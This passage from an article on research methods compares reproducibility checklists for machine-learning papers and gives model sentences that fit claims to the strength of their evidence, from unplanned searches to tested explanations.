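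Many failures go unpublished. Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers use performance as an easy substitute for judging a paper's worth, so researchers drop methods that don't beat the best existing result, and other teams waste time trying them again. In 2026, NeurIPS had a separate category for negative results, but its guidelines required the results to be surprising and to come with a deeper analysis. A list of 59 mechanisms that didn't help would be unlikely to qualify. It fits best in an appendix to the paper about the winning method, where readers need it anyway.

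### What checklists ask for

Several checklists cover parts of this procedure. Kapoor and colleagues wrote REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. It isn't meant for research on new methods, though they think parts of it could be useful there. NeurIPS requires a completed checklist with every paper. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, is shorter but covers searches in more detail.

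| Check | REFORMS | NeurIPS 2026 | NAACL 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tried | Only a description of all models trained | Only whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments | Exact number of training and evaluation runs |
| Noise floor | Uncertainty estimates | Error bars, and which sources of variation they cover | Summary statistics such as the mean and variance |
| Selection scores and reported scores | How the team selected and evaluated its models | Data splits and how the team chose its settings | Validation score for every test score |
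| Confirmation runs | No | No | No |
| Matched tuning | Reasons for the choice of baselines | Settings, but not equal effort | Range of each setting, but not equal effort |
| Other scales and data | Evidence that the findings generalize | Limits of the claims | No |
| Independent replication | Code and data that would help others attempt it | Code and data, or another way to reproduce the results | Code and data that would help others attempt it |
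| A tested explanation | No | No | No |

None of the three lists includes a confirmation run, the most useful check on a winning method. Only the NAACL list explicitly includes the number of runs. ACL Rolling Review, a review system for language-processing papers, may retain some of this approach in its current checklist, which draws partly on an earlier list by Dodge and colleagues.

A completed checklist also doesn't mean that a team did everything on it. NeurIPS accepts the answer "no" with a reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. The answers still show readers what is missing. Checklists may also change habits. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, more than 75% did. Most teams would need a few minutes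 to answer a checklist question about how many variants they tried.

### Sentences that match the evidence

A claim should name the baseline, the measure and the conditions. The compression study does this well. It reports that its best method had lower loss on new text than three named alternatives at the same model size, but did not improve storage, demonstrated speed or accuracy on a question-answering test. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* goes further and labels each result as registered, as described in advance or as exploratory.

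The sentences below use the figures from Papers A and B where possible. The other figures are invented.

| Evidence | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Unplanned search, selection scores only | "This mechanism scored highest of the 60 we tried, 0.8 points above the baseline. We have not tested it again, and luck alone could explain the gain." |
| Registered sweep, selection scores only | "In a registered comparison of four mechanisms, the best one beat the baseline by 0.6 points (corrected p = 0.03). The true gain is probably somewhat smaller." |
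| Unplanned search, fresh seeds | "We found this mechanism in an unplanned search of 60. In our only confirmation run, with ten new seeds, it beat the baseline by 0.5 points (95% interval 0.06 to 0.94)." |
| Registered test, fresh seeds and data | "We registered this test before running it. With new seeds and new test questions, the mechanism beat an equally tuned baseline by 0.4 points (95% interval 0.1 to 0.7)." |
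| Larger model and independent replication | "The gain was 0.4 points at ten times the model size, and another team found a similar gain with its own code." |
| No significant gain | "We did not detect a gain. With three seeds, we would probably have missed any gain below about 0.8 points." |
| Untested explanation | "The baseline's learning rate may fall too early. We thought of this after seeing the results and have not tested it." |
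| Tested explanation | "If the baseline's learning rate falls too early, delaying the fall should help. We recorded this prediction first, and the delay gave the baseline most of the gain." |
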